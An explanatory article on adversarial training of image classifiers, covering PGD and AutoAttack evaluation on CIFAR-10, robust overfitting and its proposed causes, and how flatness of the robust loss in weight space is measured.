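# Flat minima and the robust generalisation gap in adversarial training

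## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to small, deliberate changes in their inputs. A modern image classifier is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that turns an image's pixel values into a score for each possible class. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The trained network can be very accurate on new photographs and still misclassify an adversarial example, an image that differs from a correctly classified one by less than a person would notice. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the network as it learns and trains it on them. This makes the network more robust, but much of the robustness it gains on training images does not carry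 over to new ones.

Most experiments on that shortfall use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The attacker may usually change all of them, but none by more than 8, which is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the change $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest single entry. This limit is a substitute for requiring that the changed picture look the same to a person, which is hard to define in a form a computer can check. The attacker normally knows the network's weights.

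Random noise does much less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that noise with zero mean pushes a score up about as often as down, so over many pixels the pushes tend to cancel. Training on noise therefore gives little protection against adversarial examples. Their networks for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training and 86 to 90% after training with random noise. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%.

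### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Write $w$ for the weights, $f_w$ for the network, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th of $n$ training images with its label, and $\ell$ for the loss. The objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

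The attacker's inner problem is to find the allowed change to each image that maximises the loss, with the weights held fixed. The trainer's outer problem is to find weights that minimise the average of those worst losses. In practice, training alternates between the two. The training program takes a small batch of images, attacks each one using the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked images, and moves the weights one step in the direction that reduces the loss. It then attacks the next batch afresh, because the weights have changed.

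This procedure might not lower the objective, because the gradient ignores how the worst-case change itself shifts when the weights move. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at an exact inner maximum does give a valid direction of descent for smooth functions. Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions, because they have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily.

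### A linear classifier by hand

For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w\cdot x + b$. The margin, $y(w\cdot x+b)$, is positive when the prediction is right. The usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, rises as the margin shrinks, so the attacker maximises the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

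Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$, which is a sum of separate terms $y\,w_j\delta_j$, one for each input value. The limit applies to each $\delta_j$ on its own, so the attacker can treat them one at a time. The best choice is $\delta_j = -\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$, which contributes $-\epsilon|w_j|$. Summing over $j$ gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; y(w\cdot x+b)-\epsilon\|w\|_1,$$

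where $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. (Goodfellow and colleagues print a version in which $y$ also multiplies the penalty. That is correct only for $y=+1$.)

Take $w=(2,-1,0.5)$, $b=0$, $x=(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.4)$ and $y=+1$. The margin is $1.2-0.3+0.2=1.1$, and the L1 norm of $w$ is 3.5. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the worst input is $(0.5,\,0.4,\,0.3)$ and the margin drops by 0.35 to 0.75, so the prediction is still correct. With $\epsilon=0.4$, the margin drops by 1.4 to $-0.3$, so the classifier misclassifies the example.

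The drop equals $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs times the average absolute weight, so it grows with the size of the image, and attacking a real image is easier than the example with three inputs suggests. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, a limit of 8/255 allows a drop of about 96 times the average absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at a limit of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale.

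### One PGD attack, step by step

A deep network has no such formula. Over a short distance it behaves roughly like a linear function, so the sign of the gradient still indicates which way to push each input value, but the gradient changes as the image moves. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of full size $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. It is called descent by convention from optimisation, though the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network using PGD with a limit of 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the 0-to-255 scale. Here is an example of such an attack.

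1. Draw a random starting change, with each of the 3,072 entries between $-8$ and $8$, and add it to the image.
2. Run the network on the altered image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Keep only the signs of the gradient, and move each input value by 2 in the direction of its sign.
4. Cut any total change larger than 8 back to 8, and any colour value outside 0 to 255 back into that range. This is the projection.
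5. Return to the second step until seven steps are complete. The final image is the adversarial example.

Suppose one colour value starts with a change of $+3$ and its gradient stays positive. Steps of 2 raise the change to 5, then 7, then 9, which the projection cuts to 8. If the gradient then turns negative because the other values have moved, the next step lowers the change to 6.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients of the loss. Networks trained with the single-step method at a limit of 8 adapted to its narrow range of examples and showed no robustness to PGD. The PGD-trained network classified 50.0% of test images correctly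 under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so papers state the number of steps, as in PGD-10 or PGD-20.

### Robust loss and robust error

The robust loss is the value of the inner maximum. Robust error is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong under attack, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) use these terms this way in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and measure robust error using PGD as the attack.

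The loss can rise while the error stays the same. In the linear example, the loss is 0.29 before any attack, 0.39 at a limit of 0.1 and 0.85 at a limit of 0.4, while the error is 0, 0 and 1. The loss rises as the margin shrinks, long before the prediction flips, and keeps rising after the flip, when the error can go no higher. Training has to use the loss because the error jumps from 0 to 1 and provides no gradient to follow, but papers mostly report accuracy.

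Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of examples the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error is the share it gets right but that an allowed change can move across the decision boundary. Lowering one can raise the other. In their toy example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between neighbouring stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has zero natural error but 100% robust error, because an allowed change can move any point into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% natural error and 50% robust error.

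Two variants of adversarial training recur as baselines. The first is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues built on this split. It minimises the ordinary loss on the unchanged image plus $\beta$ times the largest divergence an attack can cause between the network's output probabilities on the unchanged and attacked images. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stable predictions and less on accuracy on unchanged images.

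*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduces MART, which trains on a strengthened loss at the attacked image plus a similar divergence term. The divergence term has more weight when the network gives the correct class a low probability even before the attack. An experiment on CIFAR-10 motivated this weighting. Leaving the misclassified 13% of training images unattacked sharply reduced final robustness, while leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unattacked made little difference.

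### Why PGD and AutoAttack figures do not compare

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also fail when one exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and how tight the bound is depends on both the attack and the network.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in PGD. Its step size is fixed, and if it is poorly chosen, the attack gets stuck at a loss well below the maximum. PGD also usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, which can round to zero when the network is extremely confident. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant doesn't change the network's decisions, but it can leave PGD with almost no gradient to follow.

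Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- APGD-CE, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- APGD-DLR, the same algorithm with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the individual attacks. Its combined accuracy is lower, at 44.04%, because different attacks succeed on different images. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

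No fixed correction converts one kind of figure into the other. *AutoAttack*, the page that accompanies Croce and Hein's (2020) code, lists each model's originally reported accuracy beside their own result. Some of the reported figures come from only part of the test set. In the selection below, RST is a method by Carmon and colleagues (2019) that adds unlabelled images to the training data. The network column gives the depth and width of each Wide ResNet, a standard architecture.

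| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Network | Extra data | Reported (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 34-10 | no | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 |
| PGD adversarial training, stopped early | 34-20 | no | 58 | 53.42 | 4.58 |
| TRADES | 34-10 | no | 56.43 | 53.08 | 3.35 |
| RST | 28-10 | yes | 62.5 | 59.53 | 2.97 |
| MART | 28-10 | yes | 65.04 | 56.29 | 8.75 |

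By the reported figures MART beats RST by 2.5 points. Under AutoAttack it loses by 3.2, on the same architecture.

The discrepancy can even vary between runs of one method. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained TRADES twice on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and changed only the random seed. One run scored 24.4% under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other scored 28.7% under PGD-10 but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. The cause was gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients no longer lead to them. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, cut the second network's accuracy to 12.2%. At those settings ($\beta=3$) seven runs in ten showed the problem, but none did with $\beta=6$ and the same batch size, so it is avoidable. Still, a gain of a point or two under PGD alone is weak evidence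 that a training method has made a network more robust.

AutoAttack has limits too, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test. RobustBench, the public leaderboard which uses it as its standard, also invites attacks designed for a particular model. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on that leaderboard at the 8/255 limit, with a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unattacked images. Plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART are still used as baselines. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its new defence on top of all three and reports results for both PGD-20 and AutoAttack.

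### Changes to inputs and changes to weights

The attacker in this setting changes only the image, with its own $\delta$ for each image, and the weights stay fixed during the attack. Researchers also add a small vector $v$ to the weights of a trained network to measure how much the robust loss rises, or make such changes during training to try to produce a better network.

A weight change also has a wider reach than an input change, since every image passes through the same weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes the worst input change as local to one example and the worst weight change as global to the model. The loss can be called "flat" with respect to either kind of change. Adversarial training directly penalises a loss that rises steeply as the image moves within its limit, but it has no term for how the loss changes as the weights move,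 and two networks with the same robust loss can differ greatly in how sensitive that loss is to weight changes.

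## The gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy

The robust generalisation gap is a network's robust accuracy on its training images minus its robust accuracy on test images, under the same attack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified nearly all of its training images under attack but only 47% of test images, a gap of about 50 points. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly (the paper prints this figure as an error, evidently by mistake), so the shortfall was mainly in robustness. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same method reached around 90% robust test accuracy with only a small gap.

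### The gap, robust overfitting and test robustness

If "robustness" is short for robust accuracy, the definition can be rearranged:

$$\text{test robustness} = \text{training robustness} - \text{gap}.$$

A network with 84% training robustness and 43% test robustness, figures similar to those from CIFAR-10 experiments in 2020, has a gap of 41 points. A new training method that cuts the gap to 10 points raises test robustness to 74% if training robustness stays at 84%, but lowers it to 40% if training robustness drops to 50%. A method can therefore narrow the gap just by making the network fit the training data less well. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same answer for every image has no gap, because its robust accuracy is 10% on both sets (CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes). The gap can also widen while the network improves. A network with 95% training robustness and 48%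 test robustness has a gap of 47 points, but it is more robust on the test set than the first network.

Robust overfitting is a fall in test robustness during a single training run. Researchers measure it as the difference in test robustness between the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and the last one, without using training robustness. The gap between training and test robustness can therefore grow without robust overfitting, if test robustness levels off while training robustness keeps rising. If test robustness falls while training robustness rises, both changes widen the gap.

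A claim that a method "improves robust generalisation" may mean a smaller gap between robust training and test accuracy, a smaller drop in robust test accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last, or higher robust test accuracy. Only higher robust test accuracy means the network resists more attacks on new images.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary training, practitioners usually train for as long as they can, since the test loss tends to keep falling along with the training loss. Rice and colleagues showed that doing this in adversarial training is harmful. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained a Wide ResNet for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), using PGD with ten steps of size 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150.

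Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust training error kept falling. Error on unattacked test images fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so ordinary accuracy alone would not have shown the problem.

The same pattern appeared on other datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It also appeared when the attacker had an L2 limit, which restricts the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of its largest entry.

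| Dataset | Limit on the change | Best robust test error (%) | Final (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | L2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |

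The ImageNet figure is the least certain. It comes from continuing to train a published model, and the final error varied by about nine points from epoch to epoch.

Because robust test error began rising so soon after the learning rate dropped, Rice and colleagues tried gentler schedules, including linear, cosine and cyclic ones. The curves became smoother, but robust overfitting remained and the best checkpoints were worse than with the abrupt drop. Larger networks also overfitted, but doubling the width of the Wide ResNet lowered its best robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. In these experiments, adding parameters improved test robustness while training for more epochs reduced it, even though both give a network more scope to fit its training data.

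Early stopping avoids the late damage by keeping an earlier checkpoint. Choosing that checkpoint by its test error would leak information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint that did best on those. On a smaller network, a PreActResNet-18, this gave 46.9% robust test error, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint of all. They then compared this result with several standard remedies for overfitting, each at its best setting:

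- L1 and L2 regularisation add a penalty on large weights to the loss.
- Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image.
- Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.
- The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 further images, which an ordinary classifier has labelled.

| Method, CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | Best robust test error (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
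| L1 regularisation | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| L2 regularisation | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Semi-supervised | 40.2 | 47.1 |

(For L2 regularisation the paper also prints a final error of 51.4%, but only 55.2% agrees with the 8.8-point difference it reports.)

The "best" column suggests why early stopping was so hard to beat. Apart from the extra images, no remedy lowered the best error by more than 0.4 points. The other remedies could at most limit the decline after the peak, which early stopping already removes almost entirely. Weak regularisation left the overfitting in place. Strong L1 or L2 regularisation made the training and test curves coincide, but it did so by making the network learn less, and the final robust test error was worse.

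In the semi-supervised runs, by contrast, robust test accuracy did not decline steadily, but robust test error swung by almost ten points between epochs, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also roughly matched TRADES. It reached 42.3% robust error, compared with the 43.4% that TRADES had reported from an early checkpoint with the same architecture and attack.

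### Catastrophic overfitting

In single-step training, a network's robustness to PGD can suddenly collapse on both training and new images, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. The gap under PGD may then be close to zero, because the network has almost no robustness even on its training images.

Catastrophic overfitting can be detected on training images by using a stronger attack than the one used in training, whereas robust overfitting appears only on held-out images, under the same attack used in training. A network can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still show robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with single steps of size 10/255 on the long schedule, the network eventually overfit catastrophically. With steps of 7/255 it did not, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% at its best to 59.8% at the end of training.

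### Too few training images

Early stopping works whatever causes robust overfitting, so we can infer little about the cause from its success. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang attribute robust overfitting to the interaction between loss curvature and the learning rate. Other explanations don't involve flatness, and the oldest is that robustness requires more data.

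Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple model of two classes. Points in $d$ dimensions scatter around a centre $\theta^*$ for one class and $-\theta^*$ for the other. The entries of $\theta^*$ are typically of size 1, and each coordinate of a point has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is then enough to build a linear classifier that classifies 99% of new points correctly. Its weights $w$ are the example multiplied by its label.

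A rough calculation shows why one example does not give robustness. The average margin on new points is about $w\cdot\theta^*$, or roughly $d$. As with any linear classifier, the attack subtracts $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. After a single example, noise dominates $w$ and its entries have a size of about $\sigma$, so the attack subtracts about $\epsilon d\sigma$. That exceeds the margin unless $\epsilon$ is below about $1/\sigma$. Averaging over $n$ examples reduces the noise in each entry to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the subtraction to about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. This drops below $d$ once

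$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2\sqrt{d},$$

leaving out constants. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any method has a robust error close to one half. For an image with 3,072 input values $\sqrt d$ is about 55, though the unknown constants mean that this is not an estimate for CIFAR-10.

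On this account, the gap should grow with the attacker's limit and the number of input values, and shrink as the training set grows. It should also depend on the kind of data. In a second model, where every input value is $+1$ or $-1$, linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each value to $+1$ or $-1$ does not, because rounding undoes a small attack. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which is consistent with the small gap on MNIST. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on increasingly large subsets of SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off while robust accuracy was still rising.

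Some of the additional data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, where stability means that predictions stay the same under attack. Unlabelled images are enough to train for stability. The semi-supervised result of Rice and colleagues agrees with this, since it was the only one of their results that clearly lowered the best error.

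With very little data, adversarial training can give a higher robust error than ordinary training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found this on small subsets of CIFAR-10 attacked with black masks of 2 by 2 pixels. These masks remove part of the picture, so the result may not carry over to the usual faint perturbations. More data can, however, widen a different gap, the difference between robust and ordinary models in their error on unattacked test data. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this for simple models in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*.

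A shortage of data is a good explanation for the gap. It explains robust overfitting less well, because the number of training images stays the same throughout a run while test robustness rises and then falls.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

The network fits different images at different stages of a run. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over all epochs. The easiest images in each class looked much alike, while the hardest were more varied, and some were ambiguous or mislabelled.

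They then adversarially trained an 18-layer network on different subsets of 10,000 images, each with equal numbers from every class. Test robustness did not decline during training when the subset contained the easiest images. It declined with a random subset and declined more with the hardest images, which failed to produce a robust network. When they trained on the full set, the loss on easy images fell first. Late in training, the loss on hard images fell fastest, and robust test error rose during the same period.

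The experiment with subsets is stronger evidence than the late rise, because it is an intervention and the late rise is only a coincidence in time. The experiment is imperfect, though, because the easy images are also less varied than the hard ones. Discarding the hard images is not a remedy, because when Liu and colleagues added images from easiest to hardest, the larger sets improved robustness, but only with early stopping. Their account predicts a larger gap when the training set contains more hard images and when training continues long enough to fit them. They also proved that, for linear models, hard examples do more harm as the attacker's limit increases.

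Adversarial training may also create wrong labels of its own. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, start from the fact that each attacked image keeps the label of the original. If the attack makes a cat look slightly more like a dog, "cat" is no longer quite the right label. Suppose the correct probability of "cat" falls from 100% to 90% for a group of similar images. Labelling them all "cat" then has about the same effect as mislabelling a tenth of them. Under smoothness assumptions, they derive a lower limit on this label noise whose leading term is proportional to

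$$\epsilon\,(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the average probability that the assigned label is correct for the unattacked image. Robust overfitting should therefore be worse with a larger attack limit or more ambiguous images, and should disappear when either is small enough. Experiments on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images bore this out.

Their most informative experiment removed the min-max game. They generated adversarial images once, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, kept them fixed, and ran ordinary training on them. The network overfitted markedly, but it did not when trained on the original images or on images with Gaussian noise at the much larger size of 80/255. So the overfitting depends on the alterations being adversarial, as the label-noise account requires.

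There is also evidence that wrong labels harm robustness more than they harm ordinary accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when networks fit randomly assigned labels on MNIST, adversarial error rises sharply while ordinary test error grows much more slowly. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry in adversarial training, where test images that lose their robustness between the best and last checkpoints are still classified correctly when they are not attacked. This matches the results of Rice and colleagues, who found that ordinary error hardly changed.

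The label-noise account conflicts with Rice and colleagues' view that robust overfitting is separate from double descent, the pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model becomes more complex. Dong and colleagues trained for far longer, at a fixed learning rate, and the robust test error of a fairly large network began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network showed only the fall and rise, and a small one only the fall. Researchers have seen the same curves in ordinary training when many labels are wrong. On this reading, the usual 200 epochs end partway through the curve.

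### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, look instead at the features a network stops using. Cars and trucks both have wheels. A network that detects wheels can rule out cats and frogs, so the feature helps against attack, but it also raises the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. The usual training label puts all the probability on one class, so any score for "truck" adds to the loss. Early in training, the benefit of detecting wheels outweighs this penalty. Once the robust loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on details that only cars have.

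Wei and colleagues estimate how much the classes rely on common features. They multiply each value in the network's last feature layer by its weight in the score for the image's own class, then average these products over the attacked test images of each class to get one vector per class. They compute the cosine similarity between every pair of class vectors and add up the positive similarities. A larger sum indicates that the classes rely more on common features.

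In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, test robustness peaked at epoch 108. The similarity measure was higher at that point than at epoch 70, but had dropped substantially by the end. The difference between the best and last checkpoints grew with the attack limit, and so did robust overfitting, which was slight at 2/255. On this account, the gap should therefore grow when training pushes the robust loss very low with one-hot labels.

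The shared-features account also predicts that softer labels will reduce robust overfitting. In knowledge distillation, a second network supplies a probability for every class, so the label for an image of a car can give some probability to "truck". With such labels, Wei and colleagues found little difference in shared features between the best and last checkpoints, and much less robust overfitting. But soft labels should also help if label noise causes the overfitting, so this result supports both accounts equally. The similarity measure is only correlated with test robustness, so the loss of shared features may cause the decline or merely accompany it.

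### Very wide networks

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, derive robust overfitting mathematically, for networks whose layers are infinitely wide. During training each weight in such a network moves so little that the output is effectively a linear function of the weights. With squared loss, the output on an image $x$ after training time $t$ then has an exact formula:

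$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\Big(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,\Xi(t)}\Big)\big(f_0(X)-y\big).$$

Here $X$ and $y$ are the training images and their labels, and $f_0$ is the untrained network. The kernel $\Theta$ describes how strongly a training step on one image changes the output on another.

The attack enters the formula only through $\Xi(t)$. In ordinary training, $\Xi(t)$ is the time $t$, the same for all images. In adversarial training, it is a diagonal matrix whose entries act as separate training times for each image, advancing at rates that depend on how the attack affects that image. In the middle of training, these times differ between images, and the network differs from an ordinarily trained one. As they all increase, the exponential term shrinks to zero and $\Xi(t)$ drops out of the formula, so the adversarially trained network ends up computing the same function as an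 ordinarily trained one. On this account, early stopping helps because it ends training while the differences between images still affect the network.

Fu and Wang tested the role of $\Xi$ by choosing its entries directly using held-out attacked images. With 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and five fully connected layers, the infinitely wide network had 4.7% robust test accuracy in its ordinary form and 21.9% with the chosen entries. Adversarial training of a finite network with the same number of layers reached 21.1%. The choice of $\Xi$ can therefore improve robustness considerably, at least in networks of this modest quality.

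The theory predicts that the gap keeps growing with training time until almost no test robustness is left. Real networks stay far from that point in a normal run. The Wide ResNet of Rice and colleagues still had 48.6% robust test accuracy after 200 epochs, and in the much longer runs of Dong and colleagues, the larger network even recovered. The theory's assumptions may explain the difference. It assumes infinite width and squared loss, its limiting argument requires small perturbations, and the attack it models has an adjustable strength instead of a hard limit. The theory describes one way long training could erase robustness, but it does not show that real networks lose robustness this way.

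### Algorithmic stability

A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the model it produces. Stability limits the generalisation gap, because a model that depends little on any single training image cannot do much better on its training images than on new ones. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues recount in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* that earlier analyses found adversarial training lacks a strong form of this property when it uses stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of updating weights on small batches.

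Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, trace the problem to the attack. Write $\pi(x;w)$ for the adversarial image that the attack makes from $x$ against weights $w$. Its expansiveness is the largest value of

$$\frac{\|\pi(x;w)-\pi(x;w')\|}{\|w-w'\|}$$

over all images and all pairs of weights more than a small distance $c$ apart. If expansiveness is high, a slight change in the weights can produce a very different adversarial image, and the next training step then pushes the two versions of the network further apart. PGD is highly expansive because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. When an entry changes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the step for that input value flips from $-2$ to $+2$.

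Tian and Mao's bound on the gap grows with expansiveness and with the number of training steps. For smooth attacks, it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of training images $n$ rises. When the test uses sign-based PGD, they can prove only that the bound approaches a constant on the order of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. The general bound is useless as a numerical estimate because one of its terms at least doubles with every training step, and a normal run has tens of thousands of steps. Tian and Mao caution that an upper bound may not explain poor generalisation, but theirs is useful for suggesting an experiment.

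That experiment replaced the sign function in the training attack with the smooth curve $\tanh(\gamma g)$, where $g$ is a gradient entry. At $\gamma=10^5$ the curve is almost the sign function, and robust overfitting set in after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. At $\gamma=10$, when each network was tested against the attack used to train it, test error did not rise and the gap was much smaller. But networks trained with the smoother attack were vulnerable to ordinary PGD, the attack that matters, even on their training images, so their gap against PGD was smaller mostly because their training robustness was lower.

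The experiment also does not separate the effect of stability from that of label noise, because a smoother attack is weaker and so should also distort the labels less. The fixed adversarial images of Dong and colleagues provide a better test, because the training attack does not depend on the weights and its expansiveness is therefore zero. Their network still overfitted, so an unstable attack cannot be the only cause of overfitting.

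## What flatness in weight space means and how it is measured

A network's weights are the coordinates of a point in weight space. The loss is flat at that point if it rises little when the weights move a short distance, and sharp if it rises a lot. The relevant loss for the robust generalisation gap is $\rho(w)$, the average robust loss that adversarial training minimises.

This definition doesn't specify the direction of the move, its length or the images used to compute the loss. A measure of flatness has to fix all three, and two reasonable measures can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders.

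### The loss along a random direction

The simplest method is to move the weights along a straight line and plot the loss. For a random direction $d$ and a distance $\alpha$, the curve is

$$g(\alpha)=\rho(w+\alpha d).$$

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* plots how the loss changes as the weights $w$ move along a random direction $d$. Each entry of $d$ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Each convolutional filter in $d$, a block of weights that computes one feature, is then rescaled to the length of the matching filter in $w$. For each value of $\alpha$, PGD is run on the training images against the network with weights $w+\alpha d$, and the losses are averaged. Ten random directions gave curves of nearly the same shape for the same checkpoint. Plotting the loss along a line took two hours on one graphics card, while plotting it over a plane took about four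 days.

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) shows that such curves are hard to compare by eye. Training with small batches made a network more robust, but its curve looked less flat. A network trained with adversarial weight perturbation looked flat in random directions and very sharp in directions chosen to raise the loss. The method of rescaling also changes how flat a curve looks. The paper's supplementary material reports that a random direction for one network has an average length of 33.1 when rescaled layer by layer and 21.5 when rescaled filter by filter. The second curve looks flatter mainly because each step along the axis moves the weights less.

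### Why the attack must be rerun

The worst change to an image depends on the weights. If the attack runs only once, against the original network, its images may no longer be the worst ones after the weights change. The loss on those fixed images equals the robust loss at $\alpha=0$ and cannot exceed it elsewhere, so the curve can look flatter than it should.

Measuring flatness on a fixed attacked input can be misleading, as the linear classifier from the first section shows. Its weights were $(2,-1,0.5)$. With a limit of 0.4, the attack changed the input $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.4)$ to $(0.2,\,0.7,\,0)$, which gave a margin of $-0.3$ and a loss of 0.85. Changing the third weight from 0.5 to $-0.5$ leaves the loss on this attacked input at 0.85, because its third entry is zero. But a fresh attack on the new weights raises the third entry to 0.8 instead of lowering it to 0, so the margin falls to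 $-0.7$ and the loss rises to 1.10. The loss on the fixed input therefore looks flat under this weight change, even though the robust loss rises by almost 30%.

Two early studies looked for a link between robustness and flatness in weight space and found none. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* attributes both failures to the studies' use of adversarial examples generated in advance against the original network, but both studies also had other problems.

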